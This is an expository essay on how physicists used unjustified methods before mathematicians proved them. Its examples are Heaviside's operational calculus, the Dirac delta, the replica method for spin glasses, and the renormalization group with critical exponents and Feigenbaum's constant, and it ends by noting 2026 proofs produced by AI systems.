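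Quantum mechanics gave the same energies as Bohr's theory, so it did not improve on his formula for the Balmer lines, but it showed that some of his assumptions were false. For example, the electron in the lowest state has angular momentum h/2π in Bohr's theory but none in Schrödinger's. A theory can evidently pass the tests of derivation, limits and new predictions over a limited range and still be wrong about what is physically happening. The new theory's wider reach counted in its favour. It gave the brightness of the lines and, as Kragh notes, finally made sense of ordinary helium. Paul Dirac's relativistic version of 1928 accounted for the fine groupings of lines.

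Explaining Balmer's formula in 1885 would have required measurements and physical ideas that physicists did not yet have, namely the electron, the nucleus and Planck's constant. Once Bohr had them, he needed only school algebra to obtain R. The lack of a mathematical language mattered in the second stage, between 1913 and 1926, but even there it is hard to name one formalism that physicists had to have. Heisenberg found the multiplication rule before he knew what a matrix was. Dirac, working independently in 1925, found the relation between p and q without treating them as matrices. Schrödinger used differential equations, which every physicist already knew, and later in 1926 he showed that his theory and matrix mechanics gave the same results.

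## How did calculating methods that worked without justification get their mathematics?

Balmer's formula described hydrogen, and explaining it took new physics. Oliver Heaviside's operational calculus, developed in the 1880s and 1890s, was instead a method for solving equations that physicists already had. Heaviside, a self-taught former telegraph clerk, wanted to know how currents change in circuits and cables after someone closes a switch. Nobody doubted the equations, and his solutions satisfied them, but mathematicians objected to how he found the solutions.

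### Solving a circuit by algebra

Suppose that a battery of voltage V drives a current I through a coil with resistance R and inductance L, which measures how strongly the coil opposes changes in the current. After the switch closes at t = 0,

L dI/dt + RI = V

Heaviside wrote p for d/dt, the instruction to differentiate with respect to time, and then treated p as a number. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, works through this example from Heaviside's book of 1899. The equation becomes (R + Lp)I = V·u, where u is a step that equals 0 before the switch closes and 1 afterwards. Dividing by R + Lp and expanding in powers of 1/p gives

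I = (V/R)·[(R/L)(1/p) − (R/L)²(1/p²) + (R/L)³(1/p³) − …]·u

If p means differentiation, 1/p ought to mean integration. Integrating the step from 0 to t gives t, integrating again gives t²/2, and n integrations give tⁿ/n!. So

I = (V/R)·[Rt/L − (Rt/L)²/2! + (Rt/L)³/3! − …] = (V/R)(1 − e^(−Rt/L))

Substituting this answer into the original equation confirms that it is correct. The current rises towards V/R, the value given by Ohm's law, and gets 63 percent of the way there in a time L/R.

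Heaviside called R + Lp a *resistance operator* because it does for a changing current what resistance does for a steady one. The operators of parts connected in series add up, as resistances do. Engineers now call the same idea impedance.

But equally valid algebra can give a wrong answer. If we expand in rising powers of p instead, we get (V/R)(1 − Lp/R + …)·u. The step u is constant after t = 0, so its derivatives are zero and the current seems to jump to V/R at once. This is nearly right only long after the switch closes. Also, p and 1/p don't always cancel. Differentiating f and then integrating from 0 to t gives f(t) − f(0), so they cancel only if f(0) = 0. Heaviside mostly avoided this problem by studying circuits in which nothing flows until the switch closes.

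Long telegraph cables led Heaviside to stranger expressions. For an endless cable with resistance R and capacitance S per unit length, and no inductance or leakage, his method gave the current at the near end as V·√(Sp/R)·u, where p means differentiation with respect to time and u is the unit step. The √p then means differentiating half a time, which is hard to interpret. Heaviside solved the same problem by Fourier's methods, got V·√(S/(πRt)), and concluded that √p·u must equal 1/√(πt). He then used this value in other problems.

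McCullough-Benner argues that Heaviside's procedure was reasonable even though it lacked a foundation. Heaviside ruled out lines of reasoning as they caused problems, and kept checking his results against known solutions and his understanding of the circuit. For example, he often changed the order of his operators although he knew this was not always allowed, writing that "reservations should be learnt by experience".

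### The Royal Society's referee

The Royal Society published Heaviside's *On Operators in Physical Mathematics. Part I* in its Proceedings, and a second part followed in 1893. The mathematician William Burnside refereed the third part. In his 1894 report, he criticised the mathematical method and advised against publication. He also recommended removing a reference to the "Quaternian professors", which he thought might cause offence. When the Society suggested that Heaviside withdraw the paper, he replied in a letter of 5 September 1894 that the idea that it was not worth printing "cannot be entertained for a moment by the author".

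*Heaviside and the Operational Calculus* (1952), a lecture to the London Mathematical Society, disputes the usual account that British mathematicians rejected the operational calculus because it lacked rigour. Mathematicians in Britain and France knew the calculus well before Heaviside was born, and according to the lecture, his symbolic methods had nothing to do with the rejection. McCullough-Benner attributes the rejection to Heaviside's use of series that diverge, like the astronomers' series for the planets.

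These series could be remarkably accurate. Dead Reckonings' *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* (2007) gives an example from the theory of transmission lines, in which x is proportional to time:

f(x) ≈ (1/√(2πx))·[1 + 1/(8x) + 9/(2!(8x)²) + 225/(3!(8x)³) + …]

At x = 4 the true value is 0.20700. The first nine terms of the series give 0.20701, but after that the terms start to grow, and the sum eventually grows without limit. Heaviside stopped at the smallest term. He also had a convergent series for the same function, but at x = 4 its terms rise to about 87 before they shrink, so it is a poor way to calculate a number near 0.2.

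Henri Poincaré had already defined, in 1886, what it means for a divergent series to approximate a function, and Heaviside's series fit his definition. Heaviside did not refer to that work. In his book he defended himself by asking whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not "fully understand the process of digestion".

### Turning p into a number

The first justifications of Heaviside's calculus used existing mathematics. In 1916, Thomas Bromwich wrote Heaviside's solutions as contour integrals, which are integrals along a path in the plane of complex numbers. *Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1930), a Bell Labs paper, credits Bromwich and K. W. Wagner with starting the work that gave the calculus a secure foundation.

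Carson (1926), in *The Heaviside Operational Calculus*, used a simpler integral. He showed that if Z(p) is the resistance operator of a circuit and I(t) is the current after someone applies one volt, then

1/(p·Z(p)) = ∫₀^∞ I(t)·e^(−pt) dt

The right-hand side is the *Laplace transform* of the current, an integral that mathematicians had known for over a century. In this equation p really is a number, and Heaviside's rules follow from ordinary integration. The transform of tⁿ/n! is 1/pⁿ⁺¹, so replacing 1/pⁿ with tⁿ/n! is legitimate. The transform of 1/√(πt) is 1/√p, which is what Heaviside's guess about √p requires. Carson found a condition under which the divergent series are valid, but conceded that nobody yet had "a completely satisfactory theory" of them.

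This justification changed engineering practice. Carson built a table of integrals so that engineers could look up solutions. The transform of dI/dt is p times the transform of I, minus I(0), so the method also works when a current is already flowing at the start. Universities began teaching the Laplace transform instead of Heaviside's calculus. In *Oliver Heaviside's Operational Calculus* (2024), Godoy Simões, who studied in São Paulo in the early 1980s, thinks he was among the last to learn Heaviside's version and describes the Laplace transform as a rebranding of it. Students still turn the differential equation into algebra and solve for the current, usually with s in place of p.

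The Laplace transform did not cover everything Heaviside had done. When a capacitor of capacitance K is connected to a one-volt battery by wires with no resistance, its current is K·p·u, the derivative of a step. This current is zero except at the instant the switch closes, yet it delivers a charge K. To satisfy Carson's equation, the current would have to be a function whose transform is K for every p. No ordinary function has this transform, because as p grows, the factor e^(−pt) tends to zero at every t > 0, and so the integral also shrinks to zero.

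### A function that is not a function

Paul Dirac needed the same object in quantum mechanics. For Heisenberg's separate states, the identity matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers by it leaves the list unchanged. A position, though, can take any value in a continuous range, so the sum over states becomes an integral. The identity then has to be something that satisfies

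∫ δ(x − y)·f(y) dy = f(x)

for every well-behaved f. This makes δ(x) zero everywhere except at x = 0, and its integral 1. According to the ordinary theory of integration there is no such function, since anything that is zero except at a single point has integral 0.

Dirac introduced his delta function in work from 1926 and 1927. *A Cauchy-Dirac delta function* (2012) finds earlier versions in the writings of Fourier, Cauchy, Kirchhoff and Heaviside. Dirac avoided errors by allowing δ in a final result only as a factor inside an integral, where the equation above removes it. McCullough-Benner compares this rule with Heaviside's precautions.

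Laurent Schwartz, the French mathematician who later gave the delta function a rigorous definition, recalled that the physicists' formulas were "so crazy from the mathematical point of view" that accepting them was out of the question. *Generalized functions with infinitesimals* (2025) quotes the remark. Sergei Sobolev had defined much the same objects in the 1930s for use with differential equations, and Schwartz developed them into a general theory between 1945 and 1951.

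He started with *test functions*, which are functions φ(x) that one can differentiate any number of times and that are zero outside some bounded interval. A *distribution* T is a rule that assigns a number T[φ] to each test function in a linear and continuous way. Any ordinary function f gives a distribution:

T_f[φ] = ∫ f(x)·φ(x) dx

The delta is simply the rule

δ[φ] = φ(0)

Nobody has to say how large δ is at x = 0. Integrating by parts suggests a definition of the derivative of any distribution, T′[φ] = −T[φ′]. For Heaviside's step,

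u′[φ] = −∫₀^∞ φ′(t) dt = φ(0) = δ[φ]

So the derivative of the step is the delta, as Heaviside had assumed. Dirac's precaution of keeping δ inside an integral became its definition.

The theory also shows where the method fails. It has no general way of multiplying two distributions, so δ² is undefined. The theory solves new problems too, such as describing the motion of a string plucked into a sharp corner. The usual equation for a vibrating string contains second derivatives, which don't exist at the corner, but the motion still satisfies the equation if the derivatives are those of distributions. According to *An improved setting for generalized functions* (2021), people who work on partial differential equations now use Schwartz's theory more than any other.

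The delta function comes closer to what people mean by a missing formalism than Kepler's laws or Balmer's formula do, because physicists had a working rule but no mathematical object that it described. Still, several formalisms could fill the gap. *On regularizations of the integral representation of Dirac delta function* (2025) recounts how Jan Mikusiński and Roman Sikorski used sequences of ordinary functions. Mikusiński also gave Heaviside's calculus a purely algebraic foundation in 1953. Other mathematicians have built the delta function from infinitely small and infinitely large numbers, and in that construction δ² does make sense.

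By the time Schwartz finished his theory of distributions, physicists had been using the delta function successfully for over twenty years, and most still calculate with it in Dirac's way. The theory added nothing to their knowledge of electrons, but the philosopher Mario Bunge described their custom of citing it for the "legalization" of functions they had reached by physical intuition.

### Averaging a logarithm

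Physicists could see that Dirac's rule was safe without knowing distribution theory. The *replica method* was much riskier, and the first important calculation that used it gave a wrong answer.

The method comes from the study of spin glasses, which are alloys such as gold with a little iron. Each iron atom acts as a small magnet, or *spin*. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way, others when they point in opposite ways, and the spins cannot satisfy all these preferences at once. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified model in 1975. It has N spins σ₁, …, σ_N, each equal to +1 or −1, and every pair interacts:

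H(σ) = −(1/√N)·Σ g_ij σ_i σ_j

Here H is the energy, the sum runs over all pairs, and the couplings g_ij are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The problem is to find the energy of the best arrangement, called the *ground state*, when N is very large.

Panchenko (2014), in *Introduction to the SK model*, restates this as the problem of a dean who has to divide people into two groups when some pairs like each other and others dislike each other. With 10,000 people, a random split puts each person in a group with about 2,500 people they dislike. The best possible split reduces this to about 2,462.

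Physicists work at a temperature T and let T fall to zero. They add up the weights of all arrangements,

Z = Σ e^(−βH(σ)), with β = 1/T

and the average of log Z over the random couplings, written E log Z, gives the energy and the entropy. The logarithm makes this average hard to calculate. The average of Zⁿ is much easier when n is a whole number, because Zⁿ is the sum for n copies, or *replicas*, of the system with the same couplings. Each coupling then appears only in an exponential, and E e^(ag) = e^(a²/2), so one can average all the couplings away. What remains depends only on the *overlaps* between replicas. The overlap R of two arrangements is the average of σ_i·σ_i′ over all spins. It is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

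For small n, Zⁿ = e^(n log Z) ≈ 1 + n log Z. Therefore

E log Z = lim (E Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to 0

This identity is correct, but physicists calculate E Zⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then put n = 0 into the resulting formula. The formula's values at whole numbers do not determine its values between them. Adding sin(πn) to the formula would leave its value at every whole number unchanged, but would change the limit by π. Physicists also let N go to infinity before n goes to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order.

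### Fewer than one arrangement

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap q. Their formula for the average of log Z per spin was

log 2 + E log cosh(β√q·z) + (β²/4)(1 − q)²

where z is a random number from the same bell curve and q solves q = E tanh²(β√q·z). At high temperatures the formula is right. At zero temperature it gives a ground-state energy of −√(2/π), or about −0.798 per spin, and an entropy of −1/(2π), or about −0.16 per spin.

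Such an entropy is impossible because, in this model, the entropy at zero temperature is the logarithm of the number of ground states. There is always at least one ground state, so the entropy cannot be less than log 1 = 0. For 100 spins, the formula implies about one ten-millionth of a ground state. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick saw the problem themselves. They called their paper "Solvable Model of a Spin-Glass", and *Mathematical aspects of mean field spin glass theory* reports that an earlier draft had "Exactly Solvable" in its title.

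In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless traced the fault to the assumption that all overlaps are equal, which becomes unstable at low temperatures. Giorgio Parisi found the right replacement in 1979 and 1980. He divided the replicas into blocks, each block into smaller blocks, and so on without end, and let the overlap of two replicas depend on the smallest block that contains both. When n goes to zero, the block sizes become numbers between 0 and 1, and the number of pairs of replicas, n(n − 1)/2, becomes negative. At n = ½, for example, it is −1/8. Parisi took the minimum of a function of the overlaps where the method called for the maximum. Panchenko uses the name "Parisi Axiom" for the rule that a maximum over a negative number of variables is a minimum.

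Parisi's calculation gave a ground-state energy of about −0.763 per spin and removed the negative entropy. Physicists then worked backwards from the calculation to a picture of the system. They concluded that at low temperatures the likely arrangements form clusters within clusters, like the branches of a family tree. Among any three arrangements, the two smallest overlaps are equal, just as two siblings are equally closely related to a cousin. This property is called *ultrametricity*, and the only explanation anyone could give for it was that Parisi's blocks had it built in.

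### A proof by another route

The proof took more than two decades, and it does not let the number of replicas go to zero. In 2002 Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli proved that the energy per spin does approach a definite value as N grows, which nobody had managed until then. Guerra's main idea was to change the model gradually into one that anyone can solve. In the simplest version, he weakened the couplings between spins step by step while strengthening independent random fields that act on each spin separately. At the end of the path the spins ignore one another. Keeping track of how log Z changes along the way gives an exact equation for every N:

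(1/N)·E log Z = log 2 + E log cosh(β√q·z) + (β²/4)(1 − q)² − (β²/4)·D

The first three terms on the right are the formula of 1975. D is the average of (R − q)² along the path, where R is the overlap of two arrangements drawn independently from the same system. Since D is an average of squares, it cannot be negative. The ground-state energy therefore cannot be lower than −0.798 in the limit of large N, so the impossible solution still gave a correct bound. The formula is exact when nearly all overlaps equal q. At low temperatures the overlaps spread out, and D measures the error.

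In 2003 Guerra replaced the single value q with random fields arranged in levels like Parisi's blocks. This gave Parisi's formula minus another term that is never negative, so the energy could not be lower than Parisi's value either. In a 2006 paper, Michel Talagrand proved that with the best choice of levels, the extra term vanishes as N grows. Chatterjee (2026) points out in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* that a "replica" in this work is literally an independent sample from the system, and there is always a whole number of them.

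Guerra and Talagrand needed Parisi's formula to choose which random fields to use and to know what value to aim for. They mostly made skilful use of known tools, such as integration by parts for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. Their proof did not explain the clusters. Panchenko writes that it established the formula "without explaining the properties" that physicists had inferred from it.

He supplied much of that explanation himself. Stefano Ghirlanda and Guerra had found in 1998 that overlaps obey a certain rule once one adds a small random term to H that does not affect the energy per spin in the limit. Suppose we have n samples and draw one more. Its overlap with the first sample is a fresh random value with probability 1/n, and otherwise it copies one of the n − 1 overlaps that the first sample already has. The rule follows from the fact that nearly all likely arrangements have the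 same energy per spin. In 2013 Panchenko proved that any system that obeys this rule must be ultrametric. His proof explains the tree of clusters by deriving it from a more general principle that also holds in many other models. It also led to a second proof of Parisi's formula. *A Constructive Proof of the Spherical Parisi Formula* (2023) notes that this second proof also covers models that Talagrand's had left out.

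Mathematicians know that Parisi's answer is right and why the clusters form a tree, but they still don't know why setting n to zero and exchanging a maximum for a minimum gives that answer. Panchenko wrote in 2014 that the original replica method "still remains a big mystery".

### What physicists did with the proof

Physicists relied on the method long before the proof. Marc Mézard and Parisi used it to predict, for example, the average total length of the shortest way to pair up N points when the distances between them are random. David Aldous later proved their answer for the simplest case, π²/12. Mézard, Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used the same ideas to develop Survey Propagation, an algorithm for finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. It could handle much larger problems than earlier algorithms.

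Physicists also applied the method to neural networks. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky studied the Hopfield network, a model of memory whose N units interact like spins. They calculated that it can store about 0.14N random patterns before recall breaks down. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner calculated that a perceptron, a network with a single output unit, can learn to correctly label up to two random examples per weight. Thomas Cover had proved the same result in 1965 by counting.

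After Talagrand's proof, some physicists restated it in their own terms. *A note on the Guerra and Talagrand theorems* uses replicas to calculate, for a simple model, the quantities whose sign determines whether Parisi's solution holds. The proof gave physicists more reason to trust the formula, and they could keep using the replica method.

One of the physicists' rules of thumb, de Almeida and Thouless's stability condition, predicts the temperature at which the assumption of equal overlaps fails. Chatterjee reports that in 2026 Jean-Christophe Mourrat and Schertzer proved that this prediction is wrong for some models in which spins interact in larger groups as well as in pairs. Nobody has yet proved that it is exact for Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's own model.

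## Why did different materials share the same numbers near a phase change?

Physicists have agreed since the 1970s on why different materials share the same numbers near a critical point, but mathematicians have proved only parts of that explanation for ordinary three-dimensional materials. The replica method, by contrast, was proved before anyone could explain why it works. The shared numbers are also the clearest case of a missing formalism, because physicists already had a model that contained the answer but did not yet know how to derive it.

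### The wrong exponent

A *phase change* is an abrupt change in the state of a material, such as water boiling into steam. At ordinary pressure, boiling water is about 1,600 times as dense as its steam. At higher pressure, water boils at a higher temperature and the two densities are closer. At water's *critical point*, 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, the two densities become equal and boiling no longer happens. Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), describes drops and bubbles of every size at this point, from atomic to visible, which scatter light and turn the fluid milky.

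Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density follows a power law:

ρ_liquid − ρ_gas ∝ (T_c − T)^β

The power β is a *critical exponent*, a number that describes how fast some quantity goes to zero or infinity near a critical point. (Here β always means this exponent, not 1/T as in the spin-glass formulas.) Iron loses its magnetism at T_c = 770 °C, and just below that temperature its magnetisation M also varies as (T_c − T)^β. Pierre Curie noticed the likeness between magnets and fluids in 1895, as Duminil-Copin (2022) recounts in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*.

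The standard theory gave β = 1/2. In Lev Landau's version, the free energy of a magnet of volume V is

F = V(RM² + UM⁴)

with only even powers, because turning the magnet upside down does not change its energy. The magnet settles at the M that makes F smallest. If R is positive, that is M = 0. If R is negative, it is M² = −R/(2U). Landau assumed that R passes smoothly through zero at T_c, so that near T_c it is proportional to T − T_c. Then M ∝ (T_c − T)^(1/2). Nothing in the argument depends on what the material is made of, so all magnets should have the same exponent, and so should all fluids, with density in place of magnetisation.

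Fluids did share an exponent, but it wasn't 1/2. According to Wilson, experiments before 1900 already put β closer to 1/3. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim compared eight substances, among them neon, xenon, oxygen and methane. Their critical temperatures range from 44 to 290 kelvin. When he divided each temperature by T_c and each density by the density at the critical point, ρ_c, the data fell close to a single curve:

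(ρ_liquid − ρ_gas)/ρ_c = (7/2)·(1 − T/T_c)^(1/3)

At 1 percent below T_c this gives 0.75. Van der Waals's theory of fluids, which has Landau's exponent, gives about 0.40.

### A magnet that someone could solve

The *Ising model* is a drastically simplified magnet. Wilhelm Lenz proposed it in 1920 and gave it to his student Ernst Ising. Spins σ = +1 or −1 sit on a regular grid, and the energy is

H = −J Σ σ_i σ_j

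where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is positive, so that neighbours prefer to agree. It also serves as a crude fluid if +1 stands for a small cell of space with an atom in it and −1 for an empty cell.

Ising solved the model for a chain of spins in 1925 and found no magnetism at any temperature above zero. He supposed, wrongly, that two and three dimensions would be no better. Rudolf Peierls showed in 1936 that a flat grid does become magnetic when it is cold enough, and in 1942 Lars Onsager announced an exact formula for its free energy. Onsager later announced the magnetisation as well, and Chen-Ning Yang published a proof in 1952. With temperature measured in units of energy, it is

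M = [1 − 1/sinh⁴(2J/T)]^(1/8)

The bracket reaches zero at T_c = 2.269J. Near that point it is proportional to T_c − T, so β = 1/8.

Duminil-Copin says that physicists of the time regarded these results as a mathematical curiosity. Yet Onsager and Yang had calculated the Ising model's behaviour exactly, without adding new physics, and the exponent was not 1/2, so the fault had to lie in Landau's approximations. Nobody could solve the three-dimensional model, but in the 1950s Cyril Domb, Martin Sykes, Michael Fisher and others extrapolated from long series and got exponents that roughly matched the experiments. The exponent evidently depended on the number of dimensions and hardly at all on the material.

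### Two numbers behind all the exponents

Other quantities have exponents too. The specific heat grows as |T − T_c|^(−α), and the response to a weak magnetic field as |T − T_c|^(−γ). The *correlation length* ξ, the distance over which spins tend to line up with one another, grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν). In 1965 Ben Widom proposed a general form for the equations near a critical point, and it ties the exponents together. One such *scaling relation* is

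α + 2β + γ = 2

The two-dimensional Ising model has α = 0, β = 1/8 and γ = 7/4, which satisfy α + 2β + γ = 2. Wilson heard Widom present his work on scaling at Cornell and was puzzled that it had no theoretical basis.

Leo Kadanoff supplied a reason in 1966. Suppose that the spins are close to their critical temperature, so that ξ is many grid spacings. Divide the grid into blocks of b sites on a side and give each block one spin. *Thermodynamical Phase transitions, the mean-field theories, and the renormalization (semi)group* (2014) suggests a majority vote. Kadanoff assumed that the blocks interact just as the original spins did, but at a different distance t from the critical temperature and in a different magnetic field h:

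t′ = b^y·t  and  h′ = b^x·h

The correlation length ξ hasn't changed, but it is b times shorter when measured in blocks. So multiplying t by b^y divides ξ by b, which requires ξ ∝ t^(−1/y), or ν = 1/y. A similar argument for the magnetisation in d dimensions gives β = (d − x)/y. The exponents are related to one another because they all come from x and y. In the two-dimensional Ising model, y = 1 and x = 15/8.

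Kadanoff could not calculate x and y or show that blocks behave like spins. Kenneth Wilson developed the tool for the calculation in 1971, according to *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff* by Wegner (2016), who worked in Kadanoff's group.

### Averaging, rescaling and starting again

Wilson's *renormalization group* is a procedure that repeats three steps: averaging over the fluctuations at the smallest scale, rescaling lengths so that the remaining system resembles the original, and calculating the new strengths of the interactions.

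Ising's chain is simple enough to do by hand. Let K = J/T, and sum over both values of every second spin. If a removed spin had two neighbours that agree, it contributes e^(2K) + e^(−2K), and if they disagree it contributes 2. The remaining spins therefore act as if they had a direct coupling K′, where

e^(2K′) = cosh 2K

The coupling starts at K = 1 and falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. From far enough away, the spins look independent at any temperature, so the chain is never magnetic.

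On a flat grid the same sum produces new kinds of interaction at every step. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff later found a rough shortcut, which is to double the remaining bonds before removing spins:

e^(2K′) = cosh 4K

If K starts at 0.30, it falls to 0.297, 0.292, 0.283 and eventually to zero. If it starts at 0.31, it rises to 0.314, 0.320, 0.330 and keeps rising, so the spins line up. If it starts at about 0.305, it does not change. This value is a *fixed point*, where the system looks the same at every scale, as the drops and bubbles do in water at its critical point. Close to the fixed point, each step multiplies any deviation by 1.68. Since each step doubles the unit of length, 2^y = 1.68, so y = 0.75 and ν = 1.34. The exact answers are K = 0.441 and ν = 1, so the shortcut is inaccurate, but better calculations use the same logic.

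Real materials have many more interactions than K. Atoms affect their second neighbours, and crystals differ in shape. Near the fixed point, nearly all of these differences shrink at every step. Only the deviation from T_c and the magnetic field grow, and an experimenter can set both to zero. *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice $(\mathbb{Z}/L\mathbb{Z})^3$* (Yuan, 2026) quotes an exponent of 0.83 for the slowest-shrinking difference in the three-dimensional Ising model, which means that it shrinks by a factor of about 1.8 each time the unit of length doubles. After ten doublings, about a three-hundredth of it is left. Xenon and a suitable magnet therefore reach the same fixed point and have the same exponents, but their critical temperatures differ because those depend on each material's original interactions.

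Physicists call this *universality*, meaning the same quantitative behaviour in systems whose details differ. Some interpretability researchers use the word more loosely, for features that recur in different neural networks. In 1971 Robert Griffiths and Kadanoff stated that the behaviour depends on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the spins, and how quickly the forces weaken with distance. A magnet whose spins can point in any direction therefore belongs to a different universality class from one whose spins point only up or down.

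The procedure also indicates when the details will affect the results. Yuan simulated cubes of at most 20 spins on a side and found γ/ν = 2.045, compared with the accepted value of 1.964. He attributes the error mainly to differences that had not yet died away in such small cubes.

### Where one-third comes from

Landau's exponents are right in more than four dimensions, because long-wavelength fluctuations have little effect there. Wilson therefore let the number of dimensions vary continuously and wrote d = 4 − ε. If ε is small, fluctuations change Landau's exponents only slightly, and one can calculate the change.

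The calculation in his Nobel lecture keeps Landau's formula but lets R and U depend on L, the length up to which one has averaged out the fluctuations. Each further bit of averaging changes them a little. For U, the result is

dU/dL = −9U²·L^(3−d)

For large L, the solution is U = (ε/9)·L^(−ε). The corresponding equation for R gives approximately R = c·L^(−ε/3), where c is proportional to T − T_c.

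The averaging can stop when L reaches the correlation length ξ, at which point R is about 1/ξ² in size. Setting the two expressions for R equal gives |c| ∝ ξ^(−(2−ε/3)), and therefore

ν = 1/(2 − ε/3)

Landau's M² = −R/(2U) still holds if we use the values of R and U at L = ξ. So M² ∝ ξ^(−2)/ξ^(−ε), and

β = ν·(1 − ε/2) ≈ 1/2 − ε/6

| Dimensions | ε | 1/2 − ε/6 | Accepted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
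| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.3264 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.125 |

In exactly four dimensions, logarithms slightly modify Landau's power law.

The closeness of the middle row is partly luck. The derivation is exact only to first order in ε, and in three dimensions ε is 1, which is not small. Without the last approximation, β = ν(1 − ε/2) would be 0.30. The next term in the proper series, +ε²/162, moves the answer to 0.340, slightly further from the true value, which is a little below Guggenheim's 1/3. Later terms eventually grow, as in Heaviside's divergent series, and theorists need special methods to add them up. The first-order result does establish that β has to differ from 1/2 below four dimensions, and roughly by how much.

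The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, quoted in Physics Today's *Wilson wins Nobel prize for theory of critical phenomena* (1982), said that Wilson's work "gave a complete theoretical description of the behavior close to the critical point". Wilson came to magnets from particle physics and borrowed some of the formalism from that field. Murray Gell-Mann and Francis Low had used equations of this type in 1954 to study how the electron's apparent charge changes with distance. Giovanni Jona-Lasinio recalls in *Analogies in theoretical physics* (2010) that he and Carlo Di Castro applied the particle physicists' version to critical points in 1969, which gave them a qualitative explanation of the scaling relations. Wilson added the explicit averaging, scale by scale, and a way to calculate numbers.

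About seventy years passed between the first signs of 1/3 and Wilson's papers. Theorists had to learn that fluctuations of every size matter, which is a physical insight. But unlike Bohr, they needed no new particle, force or constant of nature, because Ising's energy formula of 1925 was enough.

### Feigenbaum's constant

In 1975 Mitchell Feigenbaum found another universal number, this time with a programmable pocket calculator. He was studying the rule

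x_new = r·x·(1 − x)

which biologists use as a simple model of an animal population from one year to the next. When r is a little below 3, repeating the rule brings x to a steady value. Above r = 3, x alternates between two values. Above 3.4495 it cycles through four, above 3.5441 through eight, and the doublings come faster and faster until, near 3.57, x becomes chaotic. The gaps between successive doublings are 0.4495, 0.0946, 0.0203 and 0.00435. Each gap divided by the next gives 4.75, 4.66 and 4.67, and the ratio settles at 4.6692.

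Feigenbaum then tried x_new = r·sin(πx). The doublings happened at different values of r, but the ratio was again 4.6692.

He explained the coincidence with Wilson's method, applied to time. Apply the rule twice, and the middle of the resulting graph, flipped and magnified, looks much like the graph of the original rule. Repeating this leads to a fixed point, which is now a function g:

g(x) = −a·g(g(x/a)), with a ≈ 2.503

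Each repetition multiplies a small deviation from g by 4.6692, just as deviations grew by a factor of 1.68 in the spin example. Single-hump rules share this number if the top of the hump is shaped like a parabola. A flatter top, shaped like x⁴, gives about 7.28. By the early 1980s, Albert Libchaber and colleagues had seen the doublings in heated mercury and measured a ratio of about 4.4.

Oscar Lanford published a proof in 1982. He used a computer to find a polynomial that nearly satisfies the equation for g and to keep strict bounds on every rounding error. Together, the polynomial and the bounds showed that an exact solution lies close by and has the required properties. Getting from the pocket calculator to the proof took seven years.

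### What nobody has proved

No one has rigorously derived the Ising model's exponents in three dimensions, the case that matters for real fluids. Wilson dropped most of the terms that his averaging produces, and it is difficult to prove that they can safely be ignored.

Mathematicians have done better in other dimensions. They have proved that Landau's exponents are correct above four dimensions. In two dimensions, Dmitry Chelkak and Stanislav Smirnov proved that the critical model has *conformal invariance*, which means that at large scales it looks the same after any transformation that preserves angles. Even there, mathematicians have proved universality only for certain families of grids. *Ising model and percolation* (2026) notes that the existing proofs rely heavily on the particular grid, and it extends two of them from the hexagonal grid to one other.

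In three dimensions nobody has an exact formula for the critical temperature or the exponents, and Yuan lists a rigorous description of the model at large scales as an open problem. Michael Aizenman, Hugo Duminil-Copin and Vladas Sidoravicius proved that the magnetisation falls to zero continuously at T_c. *Geometric analysis of Ising models, Part III* (2025) proves a lower bound on the magnetisation proportional to (T_c − T)^(1/2). If β exists, it therefore cannot exceed 1/2, but the bound does not rule out Landau's value of exactly 1/2. Simulations give the critical value of K as 0.221654626, with uncertainty only in the last digit. Mathematicians are still working on proved limits for this value, most recently in *Upper and lower bounds for the critical point of the three-dimensional Ising* (2026).

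The best value of β, 0.326419, comes from the *conformal bootstrap*. This method assumes conformal invariance and a few other general properties, then rules out every set of exponents that would contradict them. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025), a history of the method, treats the method's agreement with other techniques as good evidence that real critical points are conformally invariant. In October 2026, *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (2026) turned the calculation into the first rigorous bounds on the exponents, which hold for any theory that satisfies the assumptions. Only universality, experiment and simulation still support the claim that the Ising model on a grid leads to such a theory.

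AI systems settled some related questions in 2026. In *percolation*, one joins each pair of neighbouring grid points with probability p, and above a critical p an infinite connected cluster appears. Mathematicians had long tried to show that there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical p, and dimensions 3 to 10 were still open. An Anthropic model proved it, as Alonso (2026) reports in *Reseña de «AI solves a ‘holy grail’ problem from probability theory»*. According to the blog Combinatorics and more, the proof goes through a much more general conjecture by Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan, which many experts had expected to be false, and comes with a check in the proof language Lean. The result is the percolation counterpart of the result that magnetisation vanishes continuously, but it doesn't give the exponents.

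OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof about the O(n) model, in which spins can point in many directions. It shows that correlations between spins decay exponentially with distance, as renormalization-group arguments had predicted for flat magnets of this kind since the 1970s. *Faster-than-power-law decay of order parameter correlations in the two-dimensional RP$^2$ model* (2026) reports that a physicist gave that proof to ChatGPT 6 Astra, which produced a similar but weaker result for a related model.

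### Why the problem gave way

Physicists had unusually good evidence. Their measurements were precise enough to tell 1/3 from 1/2, and many unrelated substances had the same numbers, so the explanation was unlikely to lie in the chemistry of any one of them. If they had measured only xenon, theorists could reasonably have looked for the cause in the forces between xenon atoms.

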